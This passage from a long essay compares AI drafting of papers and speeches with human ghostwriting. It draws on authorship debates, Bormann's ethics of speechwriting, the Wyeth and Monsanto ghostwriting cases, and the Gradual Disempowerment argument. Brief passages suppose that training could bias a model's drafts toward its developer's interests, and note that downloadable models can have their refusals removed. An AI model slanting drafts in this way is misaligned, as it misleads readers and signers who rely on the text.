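- Journals could drop responsibility and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. Models might then qualify, and Levy thinks some already should.
- They could enforce the ICMJE criteria as written and move many current authors into a lesser category, "authorship-lite". Many important papers would then have no author at all.
- They could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. This would keep most current authors and exclude models.

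Levy does not choose between these options, though he calls the last the least disruptive. In a version for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, he adds that it seems right, for now, to insist that papers have some human authors. Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that the last option is what the ICMJE's rule means. On their reading, summarised on The Ethics Blog at Uppsala University, authors are responsible for the parts they are competent to judge and must say so if they suspect something is wrong elsewhere.

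Levy was writing about whether models can be authors, but his argument also helps Jones's case. Her thesis and criticisms are a substantial contribution on any of the three options. She may meet the strict one better than most scientists do, because one person can read and check every line of a single paper. But if authors answer only for their own contributions, nobody answers for the model's part unless Jones does. Hurshman and colleagues conclude from this that she may have to vouch for the whole paper, which in a sense would make her more of an author than Smith.

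Udo Schuklenk, a philosopher at Queen's University who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, thinks editors should stop asking who the author is. His commentary, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, was part of a discussion of authorship and AI on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog in the summer of 2026. Brian Earp, one of the four people behind the Smith and Jones argument, helped invite the contributions. Schuklenk reports that some people now send his journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics, and that only some of them admit to using AI.

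Schuklenk argues that editors cannot find out who composed a manuscript, because tools for detecting AI text are unreliable, are defeated by light editing, and misclassify the prose of non-native English speakers. He also argues that editors don't need to know, because a journal's job is to certify that a paper makes a competent and original contribution. Many journals already hide authors' names from reviewers because the names have no bearing on that. In his view, a journal does need a guarantor, "an identifiable, sanctionable human" who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. He credits the idea to Drummond Rennie of the medical journal JAMA and his colleagues, who proposed it well before AI arrived. He leaves the question of who deserves credit for a paper to funders and to hiring and promotion committees.

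Levy, Schuklenk and the Smith and Jones paper would all let Jones publish under her own name, but they would disagree if she supplied the thesis and then only skimmed the draft. Hurshman and colleagues would say she is not an author, because someone who did not do the drafting must at least review it critically. If journals took Levy's option of dropping responsibility as a requirement for authorship, she would still be an author, since the idea was hers. Schuklenk would say she had vouched for a paper she was in no position to vouch for, and would hold her accountable for any false claim in it.

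Now suppose that the model came up with the thesis and Jones checked every line. Schuklenk would have no objection, because Jones can honestly vouch for the paper. If responsibility were not required for authorship, the model would have a better claim to it than Jones. The Smith and Jones argument does not cover this case, because both professors in it start with an idea of their own.

Of the three proposals, Schuklenk's is closest to the older practice of ghostwriting, since it amounts to Sorensen's rule plus a duty to check. Like the other certifications that signers give, it is weak because signing takes no effort. Someone who submits three manuscripts a week can sign a warrant for each without checking any of them. Schuklenk himself says that plagiarists will be held accountable if they "happen to get caught".

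### Objections and replies

Some philosophers think that a model's text has no author at all. On Paul Grice's influential theory, communicating means intending an audience to understand something and to recognise that intention. If a model has no such intentions, it means nothing by its words, and nobody meant the sentences in Jones's paper. Hurshman and colleagues reply that Jones supplies the intention, because she prompts the model deliberately, reviews its output and assents to it as an expression of what she wants to say. People often mean words that someone else chose, as when they sign a petition written by a campaigner.

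The reply works less well for a signer who has not read the text closely. People who sign a petition unread have committed themselves to it, but it would be a stretch to say they meant any particular paragraph. The reply therefore fits Jones, who reviews carefully, better than it fits many ghostwriters' clients. Hurshman and colleagues claim only that Jones is no less an author than Smith. They concede that she is probably less of an author than someone who conceived and wrote a paper alone, and that she should disclose her use of the model so as not to mislead readers.

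Another objection is that Smith, unlike Jones, is mentoring a junior colleague. If professors replace their postdocs with models, young researchers could lose the chance to learn, to publish and perhaps to have jobs. Hurshman and colleagues share this worry, but they say it concerns how people ought to work and has no bearing on who wrote the paper. Journals could protect postdocs by discouraging papers like Jones's without denying that she is the author. They add that a researcher at a poor institution who cannot hire a postdoc could still work as Jones does.

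This reply succeeds, but Hurshman and colleagues find a related difference harder to answer. Smith shares the credit with Charlie, who would be first author, while Jones gets all of it for the same amount of work. They think this is rather unfair and gives a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they don't recommend a policy. The ICMJE forbids listing a model as an author. In ordinary ghostwriting the signer has always taken all the credit, so in this respect Jones is more like a politician than a senior scientist.

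A third objection is that models make things up. A 2023 study that Hurshman and colleagues cite found that only 7% of the references in medical papers written by ChatGPT were real and correctly cited. Another 46% were real but had errors, and 47% did not exist. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Hurshman and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of clinical note-taking in which models invented material 1–2% of the time, about as often as people make errors. They answer the objection by saying that Jones has to check more than Smith does before she can responsibly put her name to the paper. That seems right, but it also means that Jones has to do more work than Smith, and the point of the original comparison was that they do the same work.

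False references are easy to look up, but AI can also weaken an argument in ways that no database will flag. Koki Kato, who is not a native English speaker, uses AI to improve the English in academic papers. In *An author's approval has a history*, Kato (2026) says that "sometimes AI makes my writing better and my argument worse". Only someone who remembers the intended argument can notice this, and the improved prose makes it harder to spot.

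Another difference is where a draft's ideas come from. In an editorial that appears in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, proposed that authors put any text they take from an AI tool in quotation marks, as they would with a person's words. Under this rule, Jones would have to put the entire submission in quotation marks. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in the comments that doctoral advisers also suggest wordings, and nobody expects a student to put those in quotation marks and cite a meeting. Another commenter answered that taking a large block of text from a chatbot is more like quoting than getting advice.

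Portmore has a better argument. He writes that when a model suggests an objection, the objection probably comes from an author whose work was in its training data, and a scholar should ideally find and cite that author. Charlie the postdoc can usually say where he read something. Jones can check every citation in the model's draft and still miss a source that should have been cited. She therefore has to look for missing sources, which Smith mostly doesn't have to do, though this doesn't show that Jones isn't an author.

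The objection most relevant to a conscientious user like Jones comes from outside academic publishing. In *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people should not have AI write anything meant to convey substantive thoughts, even if they give it very detailed notes and edit the result, partly because writing is an essential part of thinking. If this is true, Jones has lost something by not writing her paper, but Smith did not write hers either, so the objection applies to both.

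### How many users are like Jones?

Jones supplies the thesis, the structure and some of the sources. She reviews the draft critically, asks for changes, reviews it again and says openly what she did. The argument covers people who do all of this, and some people do. According to Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, a Professor Dobija told the audience at a debate on AI in research and publishing that she had developed her slides with Claude but that the arguments and judgements were her own.

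It is hard to tell how common such people are. Dambha-Miller (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of researchers had experimented with generative AI in their work. Yet *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports that authors disclosed using AI in at most 6% of submissions, and a study of 49 BMJ Group journals found a disclosure rate of 5.7% in 2024. Many of the 69% may have used AI only to search the literature or tried it just once, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty. But for most papers that a model helped to write, readers can't know whether the author behaved like Jones.

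Asking people how much of a text they wrote may not settle who its author is. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies found differences between the authorship people claim for text written with a model and what they measurably contributed. More detailed disclosure would help. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Robert Braun proposes in *Nature* that researchers specify where AI shaped each human contribution. But Hosseini, Gordijn and Kaebnick (2025) oppose compulsory disclosure in the title of their paper, *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*.

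Hurshman and colleagues also see reasons why accepting Jones's use of AI might produce more people who are unlike her. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, relying on models may weaken their ability to criticise a draft, and students without the necessary skills may try AI drafting. They call this a separate, empirical question. It is logically separate, but anyone who uses the argument to defend AI drafting in general needs to answer it.

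In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, Shane Ryan (2026) says that a scholar who submits an AI-generated text and is listed as its author makes a false claim, or at least a very misleading one. Ryan thinks disclosure does not fix this, because the scholar still did not do the research. But Ryan still wants such work published if it advances knowledge, and thinks the scholar deserves some credit, because writing good prompts often takes a significant understanding of the literature and someone has to check the answers.

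Ryan proposes a new kind of article, the Research-Discovery Report. The scholar would be the author of a report on how a model produced the finding. They would submit the prompts, name the models, describe the method and check whatever is easy to check, including the references. This is a sensible way to handle a thesis that came from a model, but it drops the comparison with Smith, since the signer is more like someone describing an experiment.

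Many users will fall somewhere between Jones and Ryan's scholar. Someone might ask a model for ten possible theses, reject nine, and then argue with it for a week about the tenth. A philosophy paper usually has no data, so whether this person meets the ICMJE's first criterion depends on whether choosing an idea counts as helping to conceive the paper. Pär Segerdahl, who wrote the Ethics Blog's summary, doubts that a model can make an intellectual contribution, because he thinks it cannot critically assess its own ideas as a researcher must. On that view, the person who judged the tenth thesis worth defending may have made the only intellectual contribution. But models now routinely check and revise their own arguments, which weakens Segerdahl's reason.

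Politicians don't have to come up with their own policies. Advisers and officials proposed a Moon landing to Kennedy, and it became his policy when he adopted it. Voters wanted to know what the president had decided, and he decided by adopting the idea. A byline on a research paper also tells readers who came up with the thesis, and someone who only adopts a thesis did not come up with it. A minister who takes both policy and wording from an AI model is therefore doing roughly what ministers have long done with their staff, but the authorship criteria don't clearly allow a philosopher to take both thesis and wording from one.

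## The view that ghostwriting already gave up judgment

The precedent of ghostwriting justifies AI drafting only if ghostwriting was acceptable, and some critics think it never was. In their view, a minister who takes both policy and wording from staff has already given up the part of the job that voters most need to judge, and taking them from a language model instead changes only the source.

### Bormann's argument

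Ernest Bormann, an American scholar of speech communication, made the best-known version of this case in "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (*Quarterly Journal of Speech*, 1961). Knapp and Hulbert quote its central passage in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (2017). Bormann held that audiences get to know a candidate through what the candidate says and writes, so the candidate has a duty to appear as he really is. He imagined a speech that reveals quiet humour, worldliness and a sharp intellect. Listeners learn something true if the speaker has those qualities, but if three collaborators supplied one each and the speaker has none, the speech misleads listeners about who he is, and Bormann called it "a deceit".

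Unlike the Romans who laughed at Nero's eulogy, the listeners Bormann worried about don't know that someone else wrote the speech.

Taken literally, his test rules out fewer speeches than he wanted. A speech can portray the speaker accurately even if someone else drafted it, and candidates can misrepresent themselves without any help. If Sorensen described their work together accurately, Kennedy's speeches would probably pass.

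Universities punish students who hand in ghostwritten papers, and Bormann asked why people who approve of this accept ghostwritten speeches from businessmen, governors and presidents. Apparently they do not take such speeches as evidence of the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". Bormann meant this as a reproach, but Sorensen could have readily agreed, because a president's speech is meant to announce what the president has decided, not to test the speaker as a student paper does.

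Voters do use some speeches to assess the speaker, though. They can judge a sitting president by what the government does, but when a candidate has never held high office, they may have little to go on besides speeches, debates and a campaign book. Bormann's argument is therefore much stronger against candidates than against people already in office.

Knapp and Hulbert are more concerned with how ghostwriting affects the signer. Knapp ran a communications firm for more than a decade and ghostwrote speeches and shareholder letters, and the book does not condemn the practice outright. It offers six questions to ask about any case, including whose interests are at stake, whether the audience would feel misled and, last, how the work affects the client's own authenticity. A client who relies on a ghostwriter may never master the subject or work out what they think, and may then take the applause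 as proof of their own expertise. This is the most direct version of the charge that ghostwriting gives up judgment. Knapp and Hulbert also allow that working with a good writer can add to a client's knowledge, but they measure neither effect.

### The historian's complaint

Ghostwriting also misleads historians, who use what public figures wrote as evidence of what those figures thought. In *The American Scholar* in 1953, the historian Ernest May attacked ghostwritten books by public figures as a "conspiracy against history". Mumford and Bayford (2024) take up the complaint in *Ghostwriting History*, with Winston Churchill as one of their main examples.

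In the early 1930s, while Churchill was recovering from being hit by a taxi, the *News of the World* paid him £2,000 for six columns. His former private secretary, Eddie Marsh, wrote them for £150. A historian who quotes them as Churchill's opinion may be quoting Marsh's, unless Churchill told Marsh what to say or reviewed the drafts carefully.

Churchill divided the work on his histories the other way round. He dictated much of the prose himself and left the research to assistants. He compared his method to building the Canadian Pacific Railway, laying the track from coast to coast and putting in the stations afterwards. Maurice Ashley, one of the assistants, described the job as supplying material, making sympathetic noises during dictation and checking facts.

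Churchill wrote his war memoirs with a team that included a former military secretary to the Cabinet, working from government papers he had special permission to use. The volumes reprinted many of his wartime messages but left out some of the angry replies. Churchill kept his own judgment. He decided on the story, then used other people's research to make it look better supported than it was. Mumford and Bayford call the result memoir masquerading as history.

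Churchill's books would pass Bormann's test, since they gave readers a fair idea of his mind and style. The problem was that readers assumed he had weighed the evidence before reaching his conclusions.

### What audiences know

The usual reply to Bormann is that nobody is fooled, because everyone knows that leaders have speechwriters. Linda Riley and Stuart Brown tested something close to this in a survey of business students published in 1996. According to Knapp and Hulbert, most of the students expected people in prominent positions to use speechwriters, and on average they guessed that 84% did. The students attributed this to speakers' lack of time or skill, and thought the practice could serve legitimate purposes.

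But the same students were less comfortable with speakers who gave the writer no credit, and most assumed that the speaker took an active part in developing the material. They also held the speaker responsible for any commitments in the speech, whoever wrote it. Business students probably know more than the general public about how executives work, but their answers suggest that audiences know about speechwriters and still expect the speaker to have done some of the thinking.

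Some speakers do not meet that expectation. Knapp and Hulbert describe the chief executive of a $50 billion company who spoke to business leaders about the ethical issues facing her industry. Her speechwriter later apologised to the host for her delivery, explaining that he had finished late and she had not seen the text in advance. The audience had no way of knowing that she was reading it for the first time. During the 1920 presidential campaign, Warren Harding realised halfway through a speech that he disagreed with it and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said."

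People who write for others tend to set the same condition that the students assumed. *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) reports that 71.1% of 291 public relations practitioners supported undisclosed ghostwriting of an organisation's blogs, provided that the named author supplied the ideas and approved the content. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) surveyed twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments. Most of the twenty rejected Bormann's argument, with words such as "ridiculous" and "stupid". A writer for a Swedish prime minister described spending hours talking with him to learn what he wanted to say and how. Some respondents did see an ethical problem when speaker and writer barely work together, or when lobbyists or sponsors write the speech.

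These respondents have an interest in defending their trade, and speechwriters don't always have the working conditions the respondents consider essential. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research finding that White House speechwriters were close to policy-making until the end of the Kennedy presidency. From Lyndon Johnson's time, the job went to professional writers who often had little contact with the president and knew too little about the policies they described. So Sorensen, whose account makes the best case for speechwriting, may have been unusual even among presidential speechwriters.

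Jerry Tarver, whom Świątczak-Wasilewska also quotes, pointed out that thanking the speechwriter at the end would spoil the effect of most speeches. The thanks would be harmless if audiences knew and did not mind. Speechwriters also work hard to make the words sound like the speaker's own, a skill the Greeks called *ethopoeia*, or character-making. Świątczak-Wasilewska thinks this is ethical as long as it amplifies a character the speaker already has. Bormann's test leads to the same conclusion, so he and Świątczak-Wasilewska disagree mainly about how often real speeches pass it.

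The literacy scholar Deborah Brandt interviewed ghostwriters for her 2007 article "Who's the President?" The title comes from a question by the American politician Dennis Kucinich. According to a blog summary, *Brandt's "Who's the President?"* (2012), he denounced rival candidates for using ghostwriters on their campaign books and asked, "If a president has a ghostwriter, who's the president?" If Sorensen was right, the answer is the person who makes the decisions. But the question can embarrass a candidate because voters treat a campaign book as more than a list of policies. According to another summary, *Brandt and Ghostwriting* (2012), Brandt holds that writing both confers status and marks it, so people can build a reputation by writing. On that view, a candidate with a ghostwriter gets the reputation without having done the writing.

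The defence therefore works for a speaker who chose the position, talked it through with the writer and read the draft, but not for one who reads out a text unseen, because audiences don't know that convention and would probably object to it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*, Grimm (2022) goes further and finds an "inherent deceit" in all ghostwriting. He once wrote company blog posts that appeared without his name, and recalls feeling "dirty" when he sent the first one to his wife. But the deceit seems much milder when a finance chief supplies the message for a blog post, as in one of Grimm's examples, than when the finance chief has nothing to do with it.

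### A company, an agency and a signature

Medical publishing had stricter rules than politics, and ghostwriting did more harm there. The best-documented case concerns hormone therapy for menopausal women. The drug company Wyeth sold Premarin, an oestrogen pill, and Prempro, which combined oestrogens with a progestin. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancer they developed while taking Prempro, and the litigation turned up about 1,500 documents on how the company got articles into medical journals. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct the process. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but she quotes the documents extensively and they are public.

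Wyeth chose the message first. Its marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss publications and draft outlines. By 1998 a randomised trial in women with heart disease had found that hormone therapy did not prevent further heart trouble, and in 2002 a much larger trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that it raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke in healthy women. Wyeth wanted articles that cast doubt on the cancer risk, defended the supposed benefits for the heart and suggested other uses, such as preventing dementia. American law forbids companies to promote a drug for unapproved uses, but regulators did not treat journal articles as promotion. In 2002 managers asked for at least one favourable publication a month.

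An agency called DesignWrite then wrote a first draft, sent it to Wyeth and worked the company's comments into a second. Wyeth paid $25,000 for each of four clinical trial reports and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review article. DesignWrite sent the draft to the "author", an academic physician, only after Wyeth had approved it. The physician's comments, if any, went into a third draft. DesignWrite helped submit the paper and replied to the journal's reviewers, sometimes scolding them for asking to change a sentence that carried the message. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid academics for signing, but academics benefit from publishing in good journals.

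The company settled the conclusion of one paper early. At a planning meeting in June 2000, someone suggested John Eden as the author of an article questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The writer's instructions listed reasons why progestins might not be responsible. The article came out under Eden's name in 2003, a year after the Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of the combined treatment because of harm, and it still found no good physiological basis for blaming progestin.

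Karen Mittleman, a DesignWrite employee, promised a prospective author complete editorial control and described the arrangement in flattering terms: "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" The arrangement closely resembles the one between Professor Smith and her postdoc Charlie, except that the thesis came from DesignWrite instead of the professor.

Some authors resisted. Sandra Leiblum, who received Mittleman's email, told DesignWrite that the outline had many factual errors and overemphasized hormones relative to relationships. She agreed to be an author only after the company had made her numerous changes. The article, published in 2004, still linked the loss of oestrogen to poorer self-image and lower sexual desire, at a time when Wyeth's publication plan stressed sexual health. Another author tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter credited. DesignWrite generally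 accepted authors' revisions if they didn't change the marketing message.

Academics who signed had formal authority over these papers, much like the trustees in *Janus*, and careful reviewers among them could have met most of the ICMJE criteria for authorship. The problem was that a company with a product to sell had decided what the papers would say before it picked a signer. Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry (2012) criticize the criteria on this ground in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, arguing that requiring an author to contribute to a paper's design or drafting achieves little if the first draft already contains the message.

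The articles' effect on patients is harder to show. Wyeth and DesignWrite sent 128,000 physicians a journal supplement that played down the risk of breast cancer. The supplement credited an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and did not mention DesignWrite. Fugh-Berman thinks that such marketing "almost certainly contributed" to millions of women taking hormones without a medical need for them. Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues reported in *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2011) that about half of American gynaecologists still distrusted the Women's Health Initiative. That fits her account, but doctors who had prescribed hormones for decades had other reasons to doubt the trial, and nobody has separated the effect of the ghostwritten papers from that of the other marketing.

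### How common ghost and honorary authors were

Two surveys estimated how often bylines in leading medical journals were wrong by asking corresponding authors who had done what. The surveys counted ghost authors, who contributed substantially but were not named, and honorary authors, who were named without having contributed enough.

Annette Flanagin and colleagues surveyed articles that six journals had published in 1996 and received 809 replies. Kotur (2010) reports in *Transgression in scientific communication* that 19% of the articles had honorary authors, 11% had ghost authors and 2% had both. Joseph Wislar and colleagues repeated the survey for 2008 with 630 articles from six journals, not all of them from the first survey. The share of articles with honorary authors, ghost authors or both had fallen from 29% to 21%. According to Bosch and colleagues, ghost authorship had declined significantly,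 while honorary authorship had not changed.

The ghost authors found in 11% of the 1996 articles could include university statisticians as well as company writers, and an honorary author is often just the head of the department. The figures could also be too low, since the surveys relied on authors to admit to breaking the rules. About three in ten of those asked did not reply. A 2007 Danish study by Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues instead compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials with the published papers, and found evidence of ghost authors in 33 of them. Most of these ghost authors were statisticians, who have considerable influence over what a trial appears to show.

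Editors and medical writers disagreed about the remedy. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), Gøtzsche argued that journals should insist on naming medical writers as authors, because nobody can write a paper without interpreting the data. Five professional medical writers replied that journals should require authors to disclose any writing help, and that banning writers would leave more trials unpublished. They proposed a checklist on which authors would name the writer and the source of funding, and confirm that they had controlled the paper's main points.

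The medical writers were defending their own profession, but the item about controlling the main points was a good one. Readers of the Wyeth articles needed to know that Wyeth had chosen the conclusion, and disclosing the writer's name would not have told them much.

### The glyphosate review

A 2000 safety review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's herbicide Roundup, shows how long the effects of a false byline can last. *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published it under the names of Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of Utrecht University and Ian Munro, a consultant in Canada. They concluded that Roundup, used as expected, "does not pose a health risk to humans".

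Monsanto's part became public in 2017, when a federal court in California unsealed company documents in lawsuits brought by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer. In a 2015 email, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company do the writing, so that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that this was how Monsanto had handled the 2000 review. Monsanto denied having ghostwritten the review and pointed to its acknowledgements, which thanked Heydens and several colleagues for scientific support but did not mention any writing. New York Medical College looked into the matter and said it had found no evidence that Williams had broken its rules.

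Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025) that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, and that government documents and Wikipedia articles also drew on it. Researchers kept citing it after 2017, mostly without mentioning Monsanto's role. Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review, and it did so in late 2025.

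The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, gave several reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being credited as writers. The conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other existing long-term studies. Van den Berg had also written to Williams, the only surviving author, and received no reply.

If Heydens described the arrangement accurately, the named authors gave up the drafting and many of the decisions. Whoever wrote the text, the three toxicologists also failed to review it properly, because they should have asked why a safety review relied on one company's unpublished data. Nobody answered for the paper either, because two of them had died by the time an editor demanded an explanation, and the third did not give one. The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health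 Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and American and European regulators have disagreed.

Peer reviewers and editors did not uncover either case. Plaintiffs who believed that a product had made them ill obtained the documents through the courts, and in the Wyeth litigation the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* had to intervene to make them public. Ghostwritten papers about products that have not led to lawsuits are likely to stay hidden. Even where there were lawsuits, Bosch and two colleagues noted in 2012, documents on several other drugs remained under seal. One of the three, Bijan Esfandiari, worked for a law firm that sued drug companies. All three wanted patients to sue the academics who signed ghostwritten papers, as well as the companies, but they knew of no published case in which a patient had done so.

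### Language models as ghosts

Some speechwriters have revived Bormann's argument against language models. David Murray, who leads the Professional Speechwriters Association, argued in 2023 that "good writing demands good thinking", so leaders should hire a human writer instead of asking ChatGPT for something like what they would have said themselves. Bormann would have asked why the speechwriter should do the good thinking. Murray's answer is that a speechwriter who spends hours talking with the speaker may draw out thoughts that the speaker would not otherwise have had. This answer works better for the Swedish prime minister's writer than for one who never meets the speaker.

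The research consultant Ch. Mahmood Anwar applies the medical precedent to AI in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a January 2026 guest post on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Anwar argues that using AI to correct grammar needs no disclosure, while using it to fabricate data is misconduct. Between these are uses such as having a model write an introduction, summarise the literature or turn notes into a full draft. Anwar would allow them if the author checks the text and fully discloses the model's part, but calls concealing that part "a contemporary form of ghost authorship".

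Journals cannot correct this by adding a name to the byline, as the Committee on Publication Ethics advises when editors discover a ghost author, because they do not accept a model as an author. Anwar instead proposes that authors publish their prompts, so that reviewers can see what the human contributed. The post also proposes a "humanity test", under which authors must rewrite or substantiate any section whose claims they cannot defend or trace to their sources. This rule would also have been useful for the academics who signed DesignWrite's drafts.

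The practice is probably not rare. A commenter on Anwar's post cited a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers, in which 65% thought it acceptable to have AI write the first draft of a paper, though only 8% said they had done so. Most of those who found it acceptable thought authors should disclose it.

An undeclared model does resemble DesignWrite, in that readers do not know who or what composed the text, but it does not resemble Wyeth. Wyeth paid for the articles because it wanted doctors to prescribe its drugs, and it hid its part because doctors would have trusted the articles less had they known. Anwar doesn't ask whose interest a model's draft serves. When a researcher who is behind on a deadline asks for a literature review, the draft usually serves the researcher's own interest in getting published. Readers already know that academics want to publish. They may be misled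 about how much work and thought went into the paper, which is Bormann's complaint, but no third party has chosen the conclusion to sell them something.

A drug company could still be involved if it had a model draft its reviews, saving DesignWrite's $25,000 fee, and sent the drafts to academics to sign. An academic might then truthfully disclose that the text was drafted with AI, but readers would learn no more about the company's role than they did from the "unrestricted educational grant". Journals that ask which tool an author used also need to ask who gave it the instructions.

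AI developers also have commercial interests, and a user cannot easily tell whether training has biased a draft in their favour. This matters most when the text concerns a subject such as AI regulation or compares the developer's products with a competitor's. A developer still has less control over the text than Wyeth had, because Wyeth chose the topic, argument and signer of each article, and a developer does not normally know what a given user will ask for.

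A model could also pass on a hidden interest that nobody involved in the new paper shares. Developers train models on large collections of published text, which may well include Wyeth's reviews and the many papers that cite the glyphosate review. A model asked in 2024 to summarise the evidence on glyphosate could have repeated a conclusion that Monsanto had helped to write, as human researchers did for years. Checking the model's references would not have revealed the problem, because the review was a real paper that a reputable journal had published and not yet retracted.

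## The view that an AI drafter is a different kind of delegate

Defenders of AI drafting who cite speechwriting as a precedent, and critics who think speechwriting was already a mistake, both treat a language model as a stand-in for a human drafter. Other critics worry about the human drafter's absence, because a signer who uses a model no longer has to keep a few people informed and willing to do the work.

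### Why institutions looked after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the risks of AI. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without their labour and thinking. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and administrators has a reason to educate its citizens and give them rights, and even a dictatorship needs enough people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence may be more important, and think people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence".

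If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people for it and so lose a reason to look after them. Any harmful incentives the institutions already have would remain, and AI might act on them more effectively than people did. Damage in one system would also spread to others, since a company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. No AI has to rebel for this to happen. Organisations that insist on human involvement lose out to competitors that don't, and people may eventually be unable to change course.

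Drafting is a small example of the same dependence. A minister with a new policy needs people to write the speech, brief journalists and answer letters from the public. They all have to understand the policy well enough to write about it, and some will ask awkward questions. If models write everything, the minister can announce the policy without having explained it to anyone.

However, governments never depended on speechwriters as they did on taxpayers. If every speechwriter stopped work tomorrow, leaders would give worse speeches but continue to govern. Speechwriting alone therefore cannot support a conclusion about the future of the state, and the argument applies better to the letters, briefings and reports that occupy much of a civil service. The forecast has a weakness too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's critique of this scenario and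 a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters a great deal for predictions about whole economies but much less for drafting, which models can already do.

### Objecting and resigning

Suppose the chief executive of the manufacturer had decided to close the plant but wanted the letter to shareholders to describe the plant as well placed for growth. The head of investor relations could argue, refuse to write the sentence, warn the finance director or resign. She could also leak her notes to a journalist or, if shareholders sued, testify about the meeting. A chief executive who knows this may never ask for the sentence, so nobody can count the lies that human drafters have prevented this way.

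Speechwriters sometimes publicly criticize the people they wrote for. James Fallows, Jimmy Carter's former chief speechwriter, published a long and unflattering account of the president in *The Atlantic* in 1979, while Carter was still in office.

Models also sometimes refuse requests, because their developers train them to, and a model told about the closure might object to the sentence. But models do not resign, and a refusal has little consequence for the signer. The chief executive can reword the request or try another model without anyone else having to know. If the head of investor relations walks out in February, the board will ask about the vacancy.

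She also knows about the closure because she works there, while a model in a chat window has only the information the chief executive types in. The difference shrinks when a company gives a model access to its email and files as an agent, but the company still chooses which files the model can open.

The reply is that human drafters have seldom used these powers when it mattered. Lawsuits, not the writers, exposed the ghostwritten articles that Wyeth and Monsanto had arranged. People who write for a living need the next commission, and a junior researcher who objects to a speech is easier to replace than Sorensen was.

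A model's refusals also have an advantage over one employee's refusal, since a developer's rule applies to all its customers at once. If the leading models all declined to write disguised marketing for medical journals, a company like DesignWrite today would have to use a weaker model or hire people. But developers choose those rules and can drop them, and some publish models that anyone can download and alter to remove the refusals. Losing a drafter who could resign probably changes little for everyday drafting. It matters most when a signer wants to do something seriously wrong, because a single unwilling employee can be enough to stop it.

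### Knowing the signer

When Kennedy became president, Sorensen had worked for him for eight years and could predict what he would want to say. A new speechwriter takes months to come close to that. In a few seconds, a model can read everything a politician has published and start imitating the style. That is probably all the knowledge of the signer that anyone needs to draft a reply to a constituent about potholes.

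On important matters, published texts are an imperfect guide to what the signer thinks. They contain what the signer was prepared to say in public and leave out doubts, abandoned options and later changes of mind. Someone else may also have written them. Eddie Marsh drafted some of Churchill's *News of the World* columns, so a model trained on them to learn Churchill's opinions would have learned some of Marsh's. A politician who has employed five speechwriters over twenty years has a recognisable style, and a model could reproduce it perfectly without getting any closer to what the politician thinks.

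Conversation also helps signers work out their views, as Murray argued on behalf of speechwriters. A model can interview a signer too, at any hour, but the signer has to want the interview. A speechwriter who doesn't know what the minister thinks will insist on a half-hour meeting, whereas a model will usually turn a one-line request into a complete speech.

Most signers never had a drafter who knew them as well as Sorensen knew Kennedy. In his essay on the Welsh parliament, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (2026), Joe Allen recalls that many members used to be "just reading out what a busy researcher had printed off". A model given their old speeches and voting records might match their views and style more closely than the researcher did.

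Speechwriters use models themselves, so a signer can have both a human delegate and an AI drafter. *KI in der Politik* (Markwardt, 2026) reports that speechwriters to leading German politicians say they have been writing with AI for some time. The person who knows the politician then instructs the model and can reject what it gets wrong. This arrangement may be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. An office that expects models to write its speeches has little reason to train a young speechwriter who would know the minister's mind after ten years.

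### The price of a draft

Hiring a writer used to cost too much for most purposes. Powerful people could keep writers on staff, while others paid for one on special occasions or did without.

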